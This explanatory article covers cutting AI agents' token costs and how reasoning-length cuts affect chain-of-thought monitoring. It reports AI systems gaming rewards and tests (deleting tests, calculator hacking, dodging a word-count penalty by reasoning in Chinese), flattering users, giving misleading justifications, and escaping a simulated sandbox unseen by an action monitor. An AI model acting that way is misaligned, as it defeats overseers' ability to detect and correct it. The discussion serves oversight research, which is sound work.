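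Use has been rising at the same time. Phillips mentions the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that total spending doesn't fall. For most of the boom, businesses' token spending did rise as prices fell. In August and September 2026, however, Ramp saw token use grow while spending stayed flat, which Kharazian said had not happened before. Falling prices seem to have roughly offset rising use in that period, but two months, one of them in the summer holidays, are too few to establish a trend.

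The growth of the company's own agent work matters more to an estimate than the market average. Suppose the company stays with the most capable models, their prices fall by a fifth in a year, and its runs increase four and a half times, as Google's token volume did. The duplicate read would then cost about $254,000 a year instead of $70,000. If the company instead kept its workload constant and got the full 13-fold price decline, the read would cost about $5,400. These forecasts differ almost 50-fold although the agent behaves identically in both, so a long-range estimate of waste depends mostly on which model the company chooses and how much its workload grows.

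## Removing waste without losing capability

When a wasteful behavior costs enough to be worth removing, it makes sense to start with the remedy that is easiest to undo. An operator can reverse a harness patch in minutes, but a model that has lost a useful habit in training may need more training to regain it. The table lists remedies from the cheapest to the most invasive.

| Remedy | What speaks for it | How its failure shows |
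|---|---|---|
| Fix the harness | Leaves the model unchanged and can remove an obstacle as well as a cost | The agent asks again for text the harness cut, or keeps retrying a blocked call |
| Change the prompt | Anyone can do it at once | The agent reads less and misses a requirement |
| Lower reasoning effort | One setting, often with a large saving | Incomplete work on hard tasks |
| Stop early | Also ends runs that cannot succeed | Unfinished answers and empty edits |
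| Retrain | The model no longer writes the surplus text | Losses on hard problems that the average hides |

### Fixing the harness

Some harness faults, such as the wrong Python environment that kept agents retrying imports, both waste tokens and hinder the agent, so fixing them carries little risk. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes further changes to the harness behind its coding agent. The harness cuts each tool result to 10,000 tokens unless the model specifies a different limit, and it adds optional tools only when they are needed. It adds new text only at the end of the history and lists tools in a fixed order, so earlier text keeps its cache discount.

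Suppose a tool returns a 50,000-token log in the 40-turn run priced earlier, with 30 turns left. At the same illustrative prices, cutting the log to 10,000 tokens saves 15 cents in storage and 36 cents in rereading, together about a quarter of what the run cost without the log. If the one useful line was in the part the harness cut, the agent will probably request the log again. A rise in repeated requests after the change suggests that the limit is too low.

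A harness can also catch some repetition directly. Weinberger and Hozez suggest starting with fixed rules for clear cases, such as blocking a test that has already passed if the agent has edited nothing since. That rule would be wrong for a project whose tests pass and fail at random. Simply refusing a call can also create new waste, as when GLM kept retrying calls that Claude Code's permission rules had blocked. It seems safer to return the earlier result with a note that nothing has changed, and to run the test if the agent repeats the call.

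### Changing the prompt

The simplest prompt change is to delete requests for work that nobody needs, such as a comparison of several approaches to a one-line fix. Weinberger and Hozez also recommend replacing demands for certainty with an instruction to run the relevant tests after the final edit, and again only after a change or a failure. This gives the agent a definite stopping point.

Errors in a task description can increase a model's reasoning much more than extra length does. In Weinberger and Hozez's tests, a wrong hint about the location of a fault raised reasoning 2.6-fold. A vague description raised it by 44% and had the lowest success rate of any prompt, at 83%. Splitting one request across two messages raised reasoning by 31%, while adding a long paragraph of irrelevant company background raised it by only 3%. Someone editing a prompt to save money should therefore correct it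 before shortening it.

Operators can also automate prompt changes. With Claude Sonnet 5 in DeepSeek Harness, adding a standing efficiency policy to the system's instructions cut costs by 23%, as did using software to correct the user's prompt. Every run succeeded, but there were only 15 runs of each method, on the same five waste-prone tasks as the effort adjustment described earlier.

### Lowering reasoning effort

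Lowering the effort setting can save a lot when a harness turns on heavy reasoning by default, but the setting doesn't always work. On the service that hosted their seven open models, Weinberger and Hozez found that output length stayed flat or moved in the opposite direction when they changed the setting. On Anthropic's service, Sonnet 5's output on a fixed test question rose from 154 tokens with reasoning off to 1,225 at a very high setting. A quick check that the setting changes output length as expected should come before any comparison of costs.

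Weinberger and Hozez also built eight tasks meant to reward extra thought, some of them misleading at first glance. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 solved all eight at low effort. Maximum effort raised the cost per success by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8 and produced one fewer success.

Sonnet 5, however, solved only 12 of the 25 harder software repairs at low effort, compared with 17 at the highest setting. It solved six tasks at the highest setting that it had failed at low effort, and three of these differences appeared again in a repeat run. In all three, the low-effort run missed a part of the repair that was elsewhere in the program. Reviewers should check for such omissions when effort is lowered.

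A possible compromise is to start at low effort and raise it when a run shows signs of trouble. Weinberger and Hozez simulated such a rule on their results from the hard repairs, where it triggered on about two thirds of tasks. With Sonnet 5, it did about as well as always using the highest setting, but with Opus 5, it did worse than always using low effort. On the eight easier tasks, it rarely triggered because the visible tests usually passed, so it can't catch runs that look finished but are wrong.

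### Stopping early

Ending runs that keep returning the same error prevents few successes. Cutting off reasoning is riskier because it removes whatever comes last, useful or not.

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has a budget of 2,000 tokens to work out the fewest miles a woman can walk in February if she walks four miles every third day. The model used 453 tokens to understand the question, counted ten walks starting on the first of the month, and ran out of tokens while rechecking its answer of 40 miles. The right answer is 36, because starting on the second leaves room for only nine walks. After training with a token limit, the model used 166 tokens to understand the question, which left enough for a second attempt that found 36.

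The probes described earlier avoid some of this damage by waiting until the model has settled on an answer, but they need access to the model's internals. Customers of closed models can only limit tokens or time, and they should set a separate limit for each effort level. In the hard software repairs, all six timeouts and all four empty edits occurred at high effort or above, so a limit that suits low effort may cut off high-effort runs before they produce anything.

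### How a length penalty works

Retraining changes what the model writes in the first place. One common reward comes from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), by Arora and Zanette:

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)), where z = (length − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation describe the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same question, so z measures how long an answer is relative to other correct ones. The function σ squashes z to between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.4, a mean of 4,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000, the rewards are:

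| Answer | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 3,000 tokens | −1 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Right, 10,000 tokens | 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, any length | | | 0 |

A right answer never scores below 0.6, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. Accuracy can still fall, because training raises the average reward. If the model is right 90% of the time at 5,000 tokens, its average reward is 0.64. At 3,000 tokens, it would need to be right only 71% of the time to get the same average. With α = 0.1, it would need to be right 86% of the time at 3,000 tokens to match its average at 5,000. These figures hold the mean length fixed, although it shifts as the model changes, but they show that α effectively sets how much accuracy training will trade for brevity.

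The penalty also has no natural end point. If every correct answer becomes half as long, the mean and standard deviation halve too, so the rewards and the pressure to shorten further stay the same. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, addresses this by penalizing length only above a set number of tokens. A successful run scores 1 up to that number, then loses a fixed amount each time its length doubles. Failed runs score 0 at any length. FrogNano's training also discards tasks on which all attempts succeed or all fail, so the penalty puts no direct pressure on tasks the model always solves, where cutting would probably be safest.

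### Penalizing length too early

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, found that a length reward can stop a model from learning if it applies from the start of training. Their test case, from the developers of Kimi, gives each answer

length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest).

A right answer always gets this amount, but a wrong answer gets it only when it is negative. Suppose a model makes four wrong attempts at a puzzle it can't yet solve, using 200, 400, 800 and 1,000 tokens. Their length rewards are 0, 0, −0.25 and −0.5, so training makes the long attempts less likely. If the model needs 1,000 tokens of trial and error to find the method, it stops producing the attempts it could have learned from. In the experiment, responses quickly became very short and less varied, and accuracy became unstable or fell.

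Yuan and colleagues' alternative, which they call a lazy length penalty, applies only when the response is correct, is longer than the shortest correct response by more than a set tolerance (200 tokens in the logic experiment), and the model's current accuracy is within 5 points of its best so far. When they removed the tolerance or left the penalty on throughout training, responses became shorter but less accurate.

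Tests of the method used logic puzzles involving two to eight people. Average response length over training fell by 40%, from 1,477 to 889 tokens, and final accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. The 40% is the developer's saving during training. Users would save more, because the finished model's responses fell from 2,632 tokens to 535. Accuracy on the largest puzzles rose from 70% to 87%, so the shorter reasoning didn't reduce accuracy on hard cases.

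In mathematics, average length during training fell by 33% in one set-up and by 11% and 21% in two others. Accuracy changed by less than two points in all three, so the 14-point gain should not be expected elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the method needs a reliable test of correctness. With a weak test, it would reward the shortest work that happens to pass.

The timing matters less if the model is already competent. In the same logic experiment, adding the Kimi reward only after ordinary training cut final responses to 763 tokens and raised accuracy slightly, to 82%. But this saves nothing during the first stage of training. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) also states that restricting penalties to correct answers can make training more stable, but leaves the reason open.

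### ThinkPrune and the hardest problems

ThinkPrune uses a simpler reward: 1 if the right answer appears within a token limit and 0 otherwise. Hou and colleagues trained three existing reasoning models this way, lowering the limit from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. The table compares the original models with the final versions on four sets of math problems, and separately on the easiest and hardest of them.

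| Model | Average tokens | Average accuracy | MATH-500 (easiest) | AIME 2024 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 to 3,574 | 56.8% to 57.4% | 82.9% to 83.2% | 29.4% to 27.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 to 3,370 | 65.7% to 63.2% | 88.5% to 86.9% | 40.3% to 36.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 to 4,494 | 85.6% to 82.4% | 95.1% to 93.8% | 78.8% to 72.5% |

Accuracy fell most on the hardest problems, which the average doesn't show. The first model improved overall but got worse on the hardest set, AIME 2024. QwQ-32B lost 6.3 points on that set but only 1.3 on the easiest. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each model's result on it is uncertain, but all three models lost more there than on MATH-500.

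The selection rule allowed these losses. After each round, Hou and colleagues kept the version with the shortest outputs whose accuracy on older AIME problems was no more than 10% below the original's. Because that limit is relative, a model that started at 79% could lose almost 8 points and still qualify. A stricter limit would have led them to keep versions with longer reasoning and probably higher accuracy.

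The limit applied only during training. The final QwQ-32B averaged 2,162 tokens on MATH-500 and 7,631 on AIME, nearly four times the last limit. Training had shortened its outputs, but they were still longer on harder problems, which a fixed cap at run time would have prevented.

### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different types and strengths. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens for the version trained without a length penalty.

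The researchers sampled many answers to each question and also recorded whether the most common answer was right. This measure kept improving with length even where ordinary accuracy fell. An invented example with two questions shows how that can happen:

| Reasoning | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average accuracy | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 10 of 10 right | 3 of 10 right, and 7 give the same wrong answer | 65% | 1 of 2 questions |
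| Longer | 6 of 10 right | 6 of 10 right | 60% | 2 of 2 questions |

With longer reasoning, the model's most common answer is correct on more questions, but any single attempt is more likely to differ from that answer. Someone who runs a task several times and takes the majority answer could therefore benefit from long reasoning, but would pay for every run. A customer who runs each task once is better off near the reasoning length where single-attempt accuracy peaks.

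Not every model showed the peak. Qwen3-1.7B did at least as well without a penalty as with the best one, and sometimes slightly better. The best penalty strength also varied between models and methods, so Nohara and colleagues' results don't establish a target length that others can use. Developers have to test several penalty strengths, and customers have to test several effort settings.

### Training for token efficiency in 2026

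Developers of frontier models now say they train for efficiency. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that it trained GPT-5.6 for efficiency as well as success, so that the model would reach its result in fewer steps, but it didn't publish the reward. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a co-founder of Lovable, which makes an app-building tool, reports about 25% fewer steps and 35–48% fewer tool calls than with the previous model, along with more successful projects. These figures come from a customer's endorsement on OpenAI's own page, and some of the drop could come from a feature that lets the model write a small program to coordinate several tools, rather than from training.

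The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a model that receives a reasoning-effort value with each task, which sets its token budget. During training, an attempt that exhausts the budget gets no credit for correctness, and a further penalty grows in proportion to length. On a software benchmark, the trained model matched its starting version with fewer tokens. Its score also kept rising as the budget grew, reaching 41% at an effort value of 512, so the penalty didn't remove its ability to use more reasoning.

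Beam's scores improved steadily even though its penalty also applies to failed attempts, which was part of the problem in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Beam may have avoided the collapse because it had learned to reason from examples before this training began, or because it practiced with large budgets as well as small ones.

Reflection also treats a training task as flawed if the model can answer it correctly without a chain of thought. A model can most easily earn reward while producing unneeded reasoning on such tasks, so removing them might reduce vestigial reasoning, although Reflection doesn't give this as the purpose.

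When a training reward includes penalties, it can overstate how much capability a model has gained. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the reward for its knowledge-work model, with penalties subtracted, rose by 21 points during training, but the task score without penalties rose by only 11. About half of the gain in reward came from avoiding penalties, including one for repeated tool calls. Fewer penalties may well mean less waste, but only the task score measures capability.

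Other developers target particular patterns. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes penalizing words such as "wait" and "hmm" in correct answers from a version of the model that isn't meant to reason at length. Near the end of training, math responses contained 0.6 such words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The developers didn't apply the penalty to math responses from the version that does reason at length, where these words may mark a useful change of direction. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) argues that earlier methods overlooked unproductive turns in long software tasks, and describes training coding agents to avoid them. Such turns are a sensible target because removing a whole turn saves much more than trimming the text within one.

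A length penalty can also affect tasks that the training didn't include. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained models only on mathematics and found shorter responses in science, common-sense reasoning, programming and long-document tasks, with minimal loss of accuracy. This makes retraining cheaper, but it also means developers have to check for damage well outside the training tasks.

On Biddulph's account, vestigial reasoning should appear where training doesn't penalize length. If frontier developers now reward efficiency, estimates based on measurements of 2025 models may overstate the waste in their successors.

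### Steps that matter only in rare cases

A step that is useless in nearly every run can be essential in a few. Suppose a check takes 2,000 tokens and catches an error in one run in ten. In the reward example, dropping the check lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%, but it also shortens right answers from 5,000 tokens to 3,000. The average reward rises from 0.64 to 0.71, so training would favor dropping the check. A removal test could also mislead reviewers, because deleting the check doesn't change the result in nine runs out of ten.

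In one experiment, Weinberger and Hozez instructed agents to work efficiently by opening additional files only when evidence required it and to "stop as soon as the acceptance criteria pass". On the task with an ambiguous specification, Claude Sonnet 5 passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones in 3 of 5 runs with this instruction, compared with 0 of 5 with the plain prompt.

Ten runs is a small sample, and if the instruction had made no difference, all three failures would still have occurred in runs with the instruction about one time in twelve. The records make the result more convincing because they show that the agent had not opened the file containing the actual requirements. The instruction allowed it to read more if the evidence warranted it, but the tests passed, so it had no reason to.

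If one task in a hundred were ambiguous in this way, the same failure rate would lower overall success by only 0.6 percentage points, which an ordinary test would probably miss. Weinberger and Hozez recommend keeping the instruction but explicitly requiring the agent to inspect the project when the specification is incomplete or ambiguous. The operator has to accept that the agent will then sometimes read a file that adds nothing.

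### An acceptance test

Whoever approves a cut should decide how much success they are willing to lose before seeing any results. A ceiling for this margin is the break-even point described earlier, which is the saving per run divided by the cost of a failure. For a change that saves $1 a run when each failure costs $20, the ceiling is 5 percentage points. The change passes if

(new success rate − old success rate) − 1.645 × standard error > −margin.

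The standard error measures the uncertainty in the difference, and the factor of 1.645 limits the chance of approving a change that causes a loss as large as the margin to about 5%. Suppose the old version succeeds in 450 of 500 runs and the new one in 445. The observed loss is 1 point and the standard error is 1.9 points, so the left side is −4.2 points. The change passes if the margin is 4.5 points but fails if it is 3.

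A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that capability was preserved. Opus 5 solved 17 of 25 hard repairs at low effort and 16 at the highest setting, but these results can't rule out that low effort reduces the success rate by up to 18 percentage points. Comparing the two settings task by task would narrow the range, but 25 tasks are still too few to show that any loss is small.

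At a success rate of 90%, each version needs about 450 runs for a harmless change to have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. A 2-point margin takes about 2,800 runs of each version. The break-even point for the duplicate file read was about a third of a percentage point, and testing with that margin would take about 90,000 runs of each version. For savings this small, a harness fix that leaves the agent with the same information is more practical.

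Hard and rare cases need a separate test with its own margin. Five hundred ordinary runs contain only about five examples of a case that occurs 1% of the time. The operator should collect or write such cases deliberately, including ambiguous specifications, repairs that span several parts of a program, and tools that return errors. Even if 60 runs on such cases all succeed, the true failure rate could be about 5%. If a failure would be very damaging, keeping the check may be better.

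The saving should be a fall in cost per successful task, because a token count can also fall when the agent gives up sooner or replaces many cheap cached tokens with fewer expensive ones. But cost per successful task can't replace the success margin, as Sonnet 5's results on the 25 hard repairs show. The last column adds the hypothetical $20 for each failure.

| Effort | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task | Total model cost | Total with $20 per failure |
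|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | $1.76 | $21 | $281 |
| High | 19 | $2.32 | $44 | $164 |
| Highest | 17 | $3.00 | $51 | $211 |

Low effort has the lowest cost per solved task, but it leaves seven more tasks unsolved than high effort does. That loss would exceed any reasonable limit on the drop in success rate, and low effort becomes the most expensive option once the cost of failures is included. Teams should therefore first rule out changes that exceed the limit, then rank the rest by cost per solved task.

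A change that passes should next be tried on a random share of live tasks, while the old version handles the rest. A test environment can miss most of a behavior, as happened with calculator hacking. Running both versions lets the operator apply the same margin to real tasks before switching completely.

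## Whether pressure to cut costs helps or harms oversight

Cutting an agent's costs can make it harder to oversee even if it still passes every capability test. Those tests check what the agent produced, but an overseer also needs to know how and why it acted. Developers often assign oversight to a monitor, a second model that reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring can catch mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies in time for a safeguard or a person to step in.

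An agent's actions alone often don't show why it took them. If a coding agent deletes a test file, it may be clearing out an obsolete test or hiding a failure. One written line of its reasoning can show which, even if the agent would have deleted the file without writing that line.

A removal test can't detect the value of such a line, because it only checks whether the result changes. Suppose a support agent copies the refund policy into its reasoning, then grants a refund that the policy forbids. Zeng and colleagues' judge would mark the copy as restatement, but an overseer could use it as evidence that the agent hadn't simply missed the rule.

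Vestigial reasoning can be evidence even when it misstates the reasons for a decision. The loan-approval model never mentioned nationality, but anyone who compared its reasoning about two otherwise identical applicants could see that the model treated the American more harshly. Unneeded text can also mislead. A monitor that relied on the honest-looking attempts of OpenAI's test-deleting model would have missed the cheating.

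How much a passage of reasoning contributes to the answer is a poor guide to its value as evidence, so keeping only the reasoning that the answer depends on may not be safe. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors still fail on hard prediction tasks where the model needs its reasoning to reach the answer.

### Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor

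The main evidence that cost-cutting harms oversight comes from OpenAI, whose researchers built 13 evaluations of monitorability, divided into three kinds. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes them, and the paper *Monitoring Monitorability* presents them in full.

| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the agent's input, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
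| Process | Set a task that has only a few valid solution methods | Which method the agent used |
| Outcome-property | Set a task whose output they can check for a property, such as cheating on a coding test | Whether the output has that property |

In its simplest form, the score is the share of true cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

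Monitors with access to the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than those with access only to actions and final outputs. They also did better when the agent reasoned for longer. Reducing an agent's reasoning effort is one of the easiest ways to save money, but it therefore tends to make the agent harder to monitor.

The researchers also compared models of different sizes at the same level of capability. A small model at high effort could roughly match a large model at low effort, and the small model was easier to monitor. But it needs more computation to match the large one, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". OpenAI also uses the term for the slight loss of capability that a developer may have to accept.

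Some invented figures illustrate such a tax. A large model at low effort writes 1,000 tokens at $40 per million, which costs 4 cents. A smaller model at high effort writes 10,000 tokens at $8 per million, which costs 8 cents. The tax is the difference of 4 cents a task, or $40,000 over a million tasks. At 80 tokens a second, the answer also takes about two minutes instead of 12 seconds, a delay that OpenAI leaves out of its comparison. OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability only on math, science and coding, so it is uncertain how much monitorability the extra money buys.

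Follow-up questions may provide some of the benefit at lower cost. After models had answered, OpenAI's researchers asked them questions such as whether they had done "something sketchy", and let the monitor read the new reasoning. This helped most when the models ran at low effort. An operator could therefore run agents at low effort and question only the suspicious runs. If one run in a hundred were suspicious and each follow-up took 1,000 tokens, the average run would use only 10 more tokens, plus the compute needed to read the context again. The results are preliminary, and much of the gain disappeared when the monitor saw only the follow-up answers without the reasoning.

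### Control over the chain of thought

Longer reasoning may also be harder to fake. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on problems that came with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Compliance fell when they reasoned for longer, and in one open model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

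Part of the length effect is probably arithmetic. A model that follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences will get through ten sentences without a slip 90% of the time, but through a hundred only 37%. The effect still helps an overseer, since a single slip can expose a plan. However, following a user's instruction about lowercase letters is an imperfect proxy for hiding a plan from a monitor.

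OpenAI's newer models have exceeded these figures. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-6 Astra complied with the instruction in 60.9% of them. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered the history question correctly. A customer would have paid for that text, although an overseer would have learned nothing from it.

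A model's ability to control its reasoning removes one reason to think that long reasoning is hard to fake, but it doesn't show that the model uses this ability to hide anything.

### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

Astra is also the best evidence that shorter reasoning can weaken oversight of a frontier model. OpenAI's 2025 study found that two large reinforcement learning runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability, but OpenAI warned that limiting reasoning length could give models an incentive to reason less. The system card reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol across most reasoning lengths. It attributes most of the gap to shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, including some that are empty or nearly empty.

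At medium effort, Astra writes much less than its predecessor and is less monitorable in almost every test. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the gap closed. The gap remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where the patient offers an opinion. In the health test, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

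This comparison can't isolate the effect of cost pressure because the two models differ in many ways, and OpenAI doesn't attribute the shorter reasoning to a length penalty. Astra may write less partly because it needs fewer written steps. AISI had models solve math problems without writing any steps. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got past problems that would take about six minutes.

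As models get better at solving problems without written steps, more of the text they write becomes unnecessary for the answer. Anyone who cuts text that can be removed without changing the answer will then cut more and more of the text that overseers use.

Monitors can fall back on actions, and Astra's actions were somewhat easier to interpret than its predecessor's. But monitoring actions can also fail. AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of the test runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release model with its safeguards turned off.

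### When shorter reasoning reveals more

Experiments that apply a length penalty directly have had less discouraging results. In a two-week project in early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model with the length penalty from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors an answer. They looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and counted its reasoning as faithful if it gave the hint as a reason.

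Faithfulness rose roughly in proportion to how much the reasoning shortened. Part of the increase, but not all of it, may be because short responses were already more faithful and the penalty produced more of them. For the most heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the increase remained after adjusting for the change in length.

Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. They searched the reasoning for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted as faithful. A model that wrote that the professor favors C, but that it had to think independently, and then answered C would pass this test. When the two researchers counted mentions in the same way, they closely reproduced the earlier figures for all but one version of the models. The dispute is therefore mostly about what faithfulness means.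 These invented counts show how both results can be true of the same model:

| Of 100 answers that switched to the hint | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning never mentions the hint | 30 | 50 |
| Reasoning mentions the hint but doesn't give it as a reason | 50 | 10 |
| Reasoning gives the hint as a reason | 20 | 40 |

Mentions of the hint fall from 70 to 50, while honest explanations rise from 20 to 40. The stricter measure is closer to faithfulness as defined earlier. But even a bare mention can help a monitor investigate, and in this example the number of answers that don't mention the hint rises from 30 to 50, so an overseer needs both counts. The scores also changed considerably with the hint's position at the start, middle or end of the prompt, so neither result is very robust.

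Training with the penalty also made Qwen3-4B less accurate at counting spelling errors, which bears on oversight. When given a 2,500-token text that contained one error, it was right 94% of the time before the training and 84% afterward. In half of the wrong answers, the model had checked whole paragraphs at once instead of going word by word. Asking it to think step by step brought back word-by-word checking.

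In a coding task, the model had to move one function and return the full program. The penalized version often took a shortcut and left out code that didn't need changing, and a judge that read its reasoning couldn't tell that it was going to do this. The same kind of training did make models more open about hints.

### Faithfulness and monitorability can move apart

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison, training three small models with ThinkPrune's token limit, the Kimi length reward, and a method that puts a target length in the prompt. They cite two earlier studies that disagree. In *Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025), MacDermott and colleagues found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to evade the penalty by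 reasoning in Chinese. This presumably worked because written Chinese has no spaces for a word counter to detect. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by prediction. A second model sees a patient's record, the trained model's answer and its reasoning, then predicts the trained model's answer for a similar patient. The score is

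faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the reasoning removes 30% of the errors and the score is 0.3.

This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, so no explanation could have predicted their answers well. One model originally diagnosed diabetes almost entirely from blood glucose, and its reasoning reflected that. After training, it still named glucose as the main risk factor, but it also diagnosed diabetes in about a quarter of samples for patients with normal glucose, which made its reasoning a worse guide to its decisions.

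Monitorability held up better. When a model adjusted its answer to please a user, monitors could detect this about as well after training as before, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest responses still opened with a summary of the user's views, such as "Greg is left leaning". A judge looking for waste might well mark that opening as restatement, even though the monitor relies on it to detect flattery.

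Heavy compression did hide some influences. The researchers added a remark to medical questions saying that most colleagues favored a certain wrong answer. With the shortest target length, Qwen3-4B's monitorability score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Its reasoning often still mentioned the colleagues, but presented them as agreeing with a conclusion it had supposedly reached for clinical reasons. A keyword search for the colleagues would miss this change. In Qwen3-8B, the reasoning more often left out the remark altogether.

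The loss depended more on how far training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length. One model scored 0.49 after heavy compression, while another scored 0.83 after milder compression, even though its reasoning was shorter. No single token count is safe for all models, so a developer should compare each model with its own earlier version.

### What small models and hint tests can show

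These experiments show that length pressure doesn't inevitably hide what influenced an answer, but they can't show how strong that pressure can be before it does so in a frontier model. A small model needs written steps for most hard problems, so a length penalty that preserves accuracy also preserves much of its reasoning. Astra can solve much harder problems without written steps, so the same pressure could push it toward writing no reasoning at all.

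A model can also disclose that it followed a hint in a single sentence, even when its reasoning is very short. An agent that misuses its access over fifty turns has much more to disclose. Researchers who plant a hint also know what to look for, while an overseer of live work usually doesn't. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test long agent tasks.

One problem seen in the small models did show up in a frontier model. In the health test, Astra gave justifications that looked independent, resembling the medical reasoning that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found under heavy compression. But Astra gave them even when its reasoning was long, so shortening can't be the only cause.

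A company that can read its agents' reasoning can plant known violations in a set of test tasks and give the same monitor the records from before and after a cut, instead of relying on such comparisons. If the monitor catches 80 of 100 violations with the old version and 65 with the new one, the cut has weakened oversight in a way that no capability test would show. The company should set a limit on this loss in advance, as it does for a drop in task success. It should also run the test at the effort level it plans to deploy, because a result at high effort may not hold at low effort.

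### How saving money can help overseers

Cost pressure gives developers a reason to look for badly specified rewards, which can cause misbehavior as well as waste. Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough to find them. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models on rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favored exceeding it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it. Across three tasks, the chain-of-thought monitor flagged only 18% of the runs in which a model exploited its reward, even though training had not penalized the content or length of the reasoning.

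Cost helps reveal only the faults that use a lot of tokens. Output at three times the requested length would be obvious on a bill, and someone looking for the source of the extra tokens could find the faulty reward even though the chain of thought concealed it. In another task, however, the reward made models favor responses from one company's AI over equally good ones, which needn't use any extra tokens. Calculator hacking was wasteful and deceptive, but it cost too little for a budget review to catch.

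Yan and Hewitt also found a way to make the reasoning more revealing. They had a language model examine high- and low-scoring training attempts and describe what the reward seemed to favor, then included that description in the prompt during further training. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. A developer who already searches training records for the source of waste could use the same records to produce such a description.

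Shorter records are also cheaper to review. The 40-turn run discussed earlier cost $2.08 and ended with about 180,000 tokens of context, 20,000 of them written by the agent. At $3 per million input tokens, a monitor that reads everything once adds 54 cents, about a quarter of the run's cost. A monitor that reads only what the agent wrote adds 6 cents.

Shortening the agent's record saves much more money when a person reads it. The agent's 20,000 tokens are about 15,000 words, or an hour's reading. Removing 18% of them would save less than 9 cents in tokens, but it would also save a reviewer 11 minutes, worth $11 at $60 an hour. If people review one run in a thousand, the saving in reviewer time averages about a cent a run. The shorter record is better value only if the reviewer can still find what matters in it.

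An operator can often save money without losing the record. Most of the cost of that run came from storing and rereading text. If the harness stops resending old reasoning but saves a copy in a log, the model no longer has to process it, and overseers can still read it. A reviewer could start with a shortened version and open the full one when something looks odd. Training a model never to write the text, by contrast, leaves no copy to review.

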